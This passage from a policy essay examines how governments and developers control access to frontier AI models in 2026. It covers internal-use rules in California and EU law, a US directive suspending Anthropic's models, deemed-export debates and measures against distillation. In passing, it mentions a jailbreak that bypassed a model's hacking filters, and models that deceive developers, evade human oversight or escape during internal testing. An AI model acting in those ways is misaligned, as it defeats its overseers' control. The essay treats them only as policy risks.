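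In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) warns that safeguards must also cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". MacCarthy and Beier make the same argument from the summer's incidents, in which the harm occurred before the companies released the models involved. If legal duties begin only at release, a developer can avoid them by keeping its most dangerous model private.

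### What California and the European Union require

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the EU. They found that "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release in most of the texts, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries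 are not made public, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

The Act does not require a developer to reach a particular security level or to get permission before using a dangerous model internally. Its duty to report "critical safety incidents" is also fairly narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face can happen without either. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to defeat controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

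In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to companies that place a model on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its explanatory text also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, the same text says that models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, should always be subject to the relevant duties. It is therefore unclear how far the Act applies to a very capable model that its developer never sells.

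The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of models headed for the market to assess risks and protect the weights throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI says in its governance framework that its risk assessments "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". California's rules cover a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face incident more clearly than Europe's do, provided it was trained with enough computing power to be a "frontier model" under the Californian law.

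### Keeping a model internal for a limited time

Many of these drawbacks come from keeping a model private indefinitely. AI Frontiers raises concerns about hidden models but supports developers spending months testing models before release. In its version of the adaptation buffer that Toner describes, defenders use the new model to find and repair flaws before the model is released.

Internal tests have already led to some repairs. While OpenAI was measuring Astra's ability to write browser exploits, the model found two unknown flaws, which the company began reporting to the browser engine's maintainers before the release. OpenAI also reported flaws that its models found in another company's software during the Hugging Face review. A developer can do this much with its own staff, then give selected partners access to check their own products.

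The internal period also gives a developer time to warn others. OpenAI gave notice in August that Astra might be Critical, almost four weeks before the model's release. In the notice, the company said it would test the model's capabilities with government agencies and selected safety organisations. Four weeks is too short to replace old equipment, but security teams could prepare for more attacks.

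Testing a model in private is safer than releasing it only if the developer can contain it, and the Hugging Face incident happened during this kind of testing. A long delay is also less useful, because other developers may build models with the same ability while most defenders are still waiting for access. A developer has a good case for a private period if it sets an end date, fixes the flaws the model finds and lets outsiders check its containment. If the developer keeps extending the period while using the model to speed up its own research, the public bears the risk that the model will be stolen or escape, and is little better prepared as a result of the delay.

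## Government control over who may use a model

The developer decides who may use its model under vetting, filtering and internal use, but a government can take over that decision. Governments have long restricted exports of weapons, chips and technical designs. These rules extend fairly easily to model weights, which someone can send abroad as a file. They work poorly for the use of a served model, because the weights can stay in the provider's data centre while only questions and answers cross the border. To control use, a state has to restrict the answers or the right to ask for them.

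In June 2026 the US government tried a voluntary and a compulsory form of this control within two weeks.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

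The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The public may wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners' early access comes first. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

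The government can use the time to repair its own systems. The order also created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate searches for software flaws and the distribution of patches. This is sensible because the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems would collect sensitive details about the models, which could attract attackers. Early government access can therefore help defenders, but it also gives spies another organisation to target.

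### Eighteen days without Fable

A week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to vetted users. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person (Bloomberg, 2026). The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff (Fortune, 2026).

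Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not readily tell which customers were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The rule about foreigners thus blocked Americans too. A provider can apply a nationality rule to a mass service only if it knows who its customers are, and checking self-reported details would not have stopped the resellers who invent identities for Chinese distillers.

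Anthropic then worked with the government and widened Fable's filters until they blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. More than 100 American institutions regained access to the model, according to *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

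Mythos, the less restricted model, became available again before Fable, the safer one. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about strangers bypassing Fable's filters, because Anthropic knew who its Mythos customers were.

The interruption itself could have prevented only a little harm. If, in the earlier model, a state can do 20% as much harm through the service as with the full capability, and has a 10% chance of stealing the weights, closing the service for 18 days would prevent about as much harm as the state could do in three days with the full capability. The wider filters probably mattered more because they stayed in place after Fable returned.

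### OpenAI's limited preview

Also on June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, including its strongest version, Sol, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes him calling the change "bad news" and attributing it to a government request. The newsletter article *Washington Clears GPT-5.6*, citing Quartz, reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that federal officials had cleared each one.

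OpenAI complied but said that such approval should not become the norm. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported in mid-July that the Trump administration had begun deciding which companies could have early access to new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

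Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. He argues that no single step created it, but that other developers had good reason to treat a government request as an order after the government took Anthropic's models off the market. The White House official's denial could be literally true and Conner could still be right, because a government doesn't need formal approval power if no developer is willing to refuse its requests.

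The White House had also made an informal request about Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, and that the government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already poor relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

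### Whether access counts as an export

The June directive had a firmer legal form than these requests. Lutnick issued it as an *"is informed" letter*, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters name particular buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

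Lutnick cited both a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, and a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to require a licence for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. If an engineer in California shows a foreign colleague the design of a restricted chip, the law can treat this as shipping the design abroad.

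Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a conversation with a model fits this definition. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users see its answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. However, an Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive the technology.

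The department could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a rival with enough answers can train its own model. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Export rules exclude *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes laboriously recover the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make chatting with a model a release. The White House had itself written in April that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Defense One (2026).

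The essay also considers other legal routes to the same result.

| Legal approach | What the government would control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Treat access as an export of the model | The model's technology | Users never see that technology |
| Treat some answers as exports | Information needed to develop items already under control | The June letter named two models, not any answers or the items they might help develop |
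| Put model weights on the list of controlled items | The weights | The Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have done this in May 2025 |
| Use sanctions law | The service | The law protects "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter |

American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a state can restrict the use of a model without treating that use as a transfer of the weights. Restricting particular answers, an idea the essay credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, would target the danger most directly. A provider could block working exploits for everyone and still let a foreign accountant use the model. But officials would have to specify in advance which answers were dangerous, and the report of a Russian-linked espionage campaign showed how much harm a state can do with ordinary answers.

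An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. The withdrawal of the controls made a court ruling on that question much less urgent.

### The government's reasons and its critics

Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through others. Anthropic gave a narrower account, saying the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak that let users get Fable's help with certain hacking tasks, such as finding software flaws. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that summarised the dispute, adds that Anthropic had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic also considered the weaknesses minor and common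 to other AI models.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, judged that the action had no factual basis. The law firm Mayer Brown had doubts about the law but thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's finding of risk a factual basis in the public record. Both could be right if Stamos meant the jailbreak and the firm meant the models' abilities in general. The wider worry was reasonable, since Russian and Chinese state users had worked with weaker Claude models and American agencies later said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. But the government has not published evidence that this jailbreak made Fable more dangerous than competing models still on sale.

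The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, defends the controls because they kept China and other adversaries from using the models. That is true for the 18 days, but the controls also kept the models from every defender who was not an adversary. Nationality was a poor test for either danger, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak just as a foreign one can, and an intelligence service can rent an account under an American name.

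Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The article says an Amazon report about a jailbreak apparently prompted the decision. It also objects to the timing, because acting after release disrupts customers who already rely on the model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

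Anthropic's poor relationship with the administration makes the government's motive harder to judge. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled it out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, because it suggests the government was worried about powerful models in general. The two cases still differ, since OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received a legal order after its launch.

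Foreign customers lost access through no fault of their own. Tech Policy Press argues that few foreign businesses will want to depend heavily on models that the US government can switch off overnight, and that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI for them. Stratfor warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. American providers could no longer monitor or ban hostile users who moved to those models.

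Most of these critics would accept the government having some power. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Officials could still act quickly under such a law, but they would have to defend the decision afterwards.

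### The unpublished framework

The government completed the voluntary framework around the end of July and has not released it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit suing for them.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's own index of what it is withholding, which comes to 60 pages:

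- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government identified as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE;
- 28 messages, totalling 46 pages, that told AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages run from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, to September 17. The index does not name the models, but it shows that officials were clearing partners throughout the summer. The government justifies the secrecy on national security grounds and because it took the partner names from developers' confidential customer lists.

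Some secrecy is reasonable. A published list of everyone with early access would help attackers choose whom to hack, and details of the classified test might help a developer train its model to score below the threshold. The case for keeping the general rules for taking part secret seems weaker. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, an ally whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

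Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking for favouritism. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly approves its own party as a trusted partner before an election, but not the opposition. When Anthropic or OpenAI chooses its own partners, it may favour large customers. A government has different temptations, and a company it excludes cannot switch to another government.

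Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also excludes open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI for an advocacy firm, said that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Washington can ask OpenAI to wait, but it has no way to recall a Chinese model's weights once people have downloaded them. Controlling who gets early use of an American model can therefore delay access to its abilities only until an open-weight model catches up.

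### Measures against distillation

Government control over the use of a model is most easily justified when the user is copying it. On April 23, before the dispute over Fable, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign groups based mainly in China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Kratsios promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American developers and to explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. The Next Web noted that the memorandum was not binding and announced no sanctions.

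Sharing intelligence is useful because distillers spread their requests across several providers and cloud platforms, so one company may see only part of a campaign. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5 added a request for defence and intelligence officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" to protect models from theft or replication. The memorandum treats stolen weights and copied abilities as parts of one problem.

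Congress has considered stronger measures. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced on April 22, would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. Sanctions have an advantage over account bans because they can still make it harder for a developer to do business after it has trained a student model, which the provider cannot recall.

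The fairness of a public list depends on the evidence behind it. The mistake about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the American agencies' September advisory does little harm in a warning to providers, but a similar mistake would matter a great deal in a decision to sanction a company.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that NSTM-4 needs further measures to address the link between distillation and access to advanced semiconductors, and specific ways to hold distillers accountable. Addressing this link is reasonable because a distiller needs chips to train its student model and cannot get them by opening fake accounts with an AI provider. But existing chip controls have not prevented Chinese developers from training models a few months behind the leaders.

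Wildeford and Bearman favour standards for checking customers' identities, which would address the weakness that the June directive exposed. If all major providers had to meet them, a distiller banned by one company could not simply move to a competitor with looser checks, and a future government order could exclude particular customers without closing the whole service. But honest users who now need only an email address and a payment card might have to hand over identity documents for ordinary work.

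LawAI, a research organisation that studies law and AI, stresses that distillation is common practice in AI development. Kratsios himself has called its legitimate use a vital part of creating open models. Engine, a group that represents American startups, argues in *AI Essentials* that unauthorised extraction on an industrial scale deserves scrutiny, but that the government should recognise that distillation "itself isn't an offense". A law that banned the technique would also restrict American researchers and small companies that train models on outputs they have permission to use. False identities, stolen payment cards and large coordinated networks of accounts are better targets, because honest developers don't need them.

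The White House took a similar position in July, when it accused Moonshot of copying Fable but defended open-weight models and legitimate distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai instead see the American campaign as a new round of technology controls that reflects unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Clear rules about conduct that also apply to American companies would be the best answer to that suspicion.

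### China's draft export controls

China has proposed a different boundary. On October 16 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. A Chinese developer might therefore need a licence to run a restricted model in a foreign data centre, but not to serve foreign customers from one in China.

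The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

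Lutnick's directive barred foreigners from using two models even if the weights never moved. China's draft would restrict where a model may be sent but not who may use it, as American developers chose to do themselves. This approach avoids the dispute over whether a model's answer counts as an export, and foreign customers need not fear suddenly losing their service. But it would not stop a foreign spy from asking a restricted Chinese model for an exploit, or a foreign developer from distilling the model. China would have to rely on the safeguards of the company that serves the model to prevent either.
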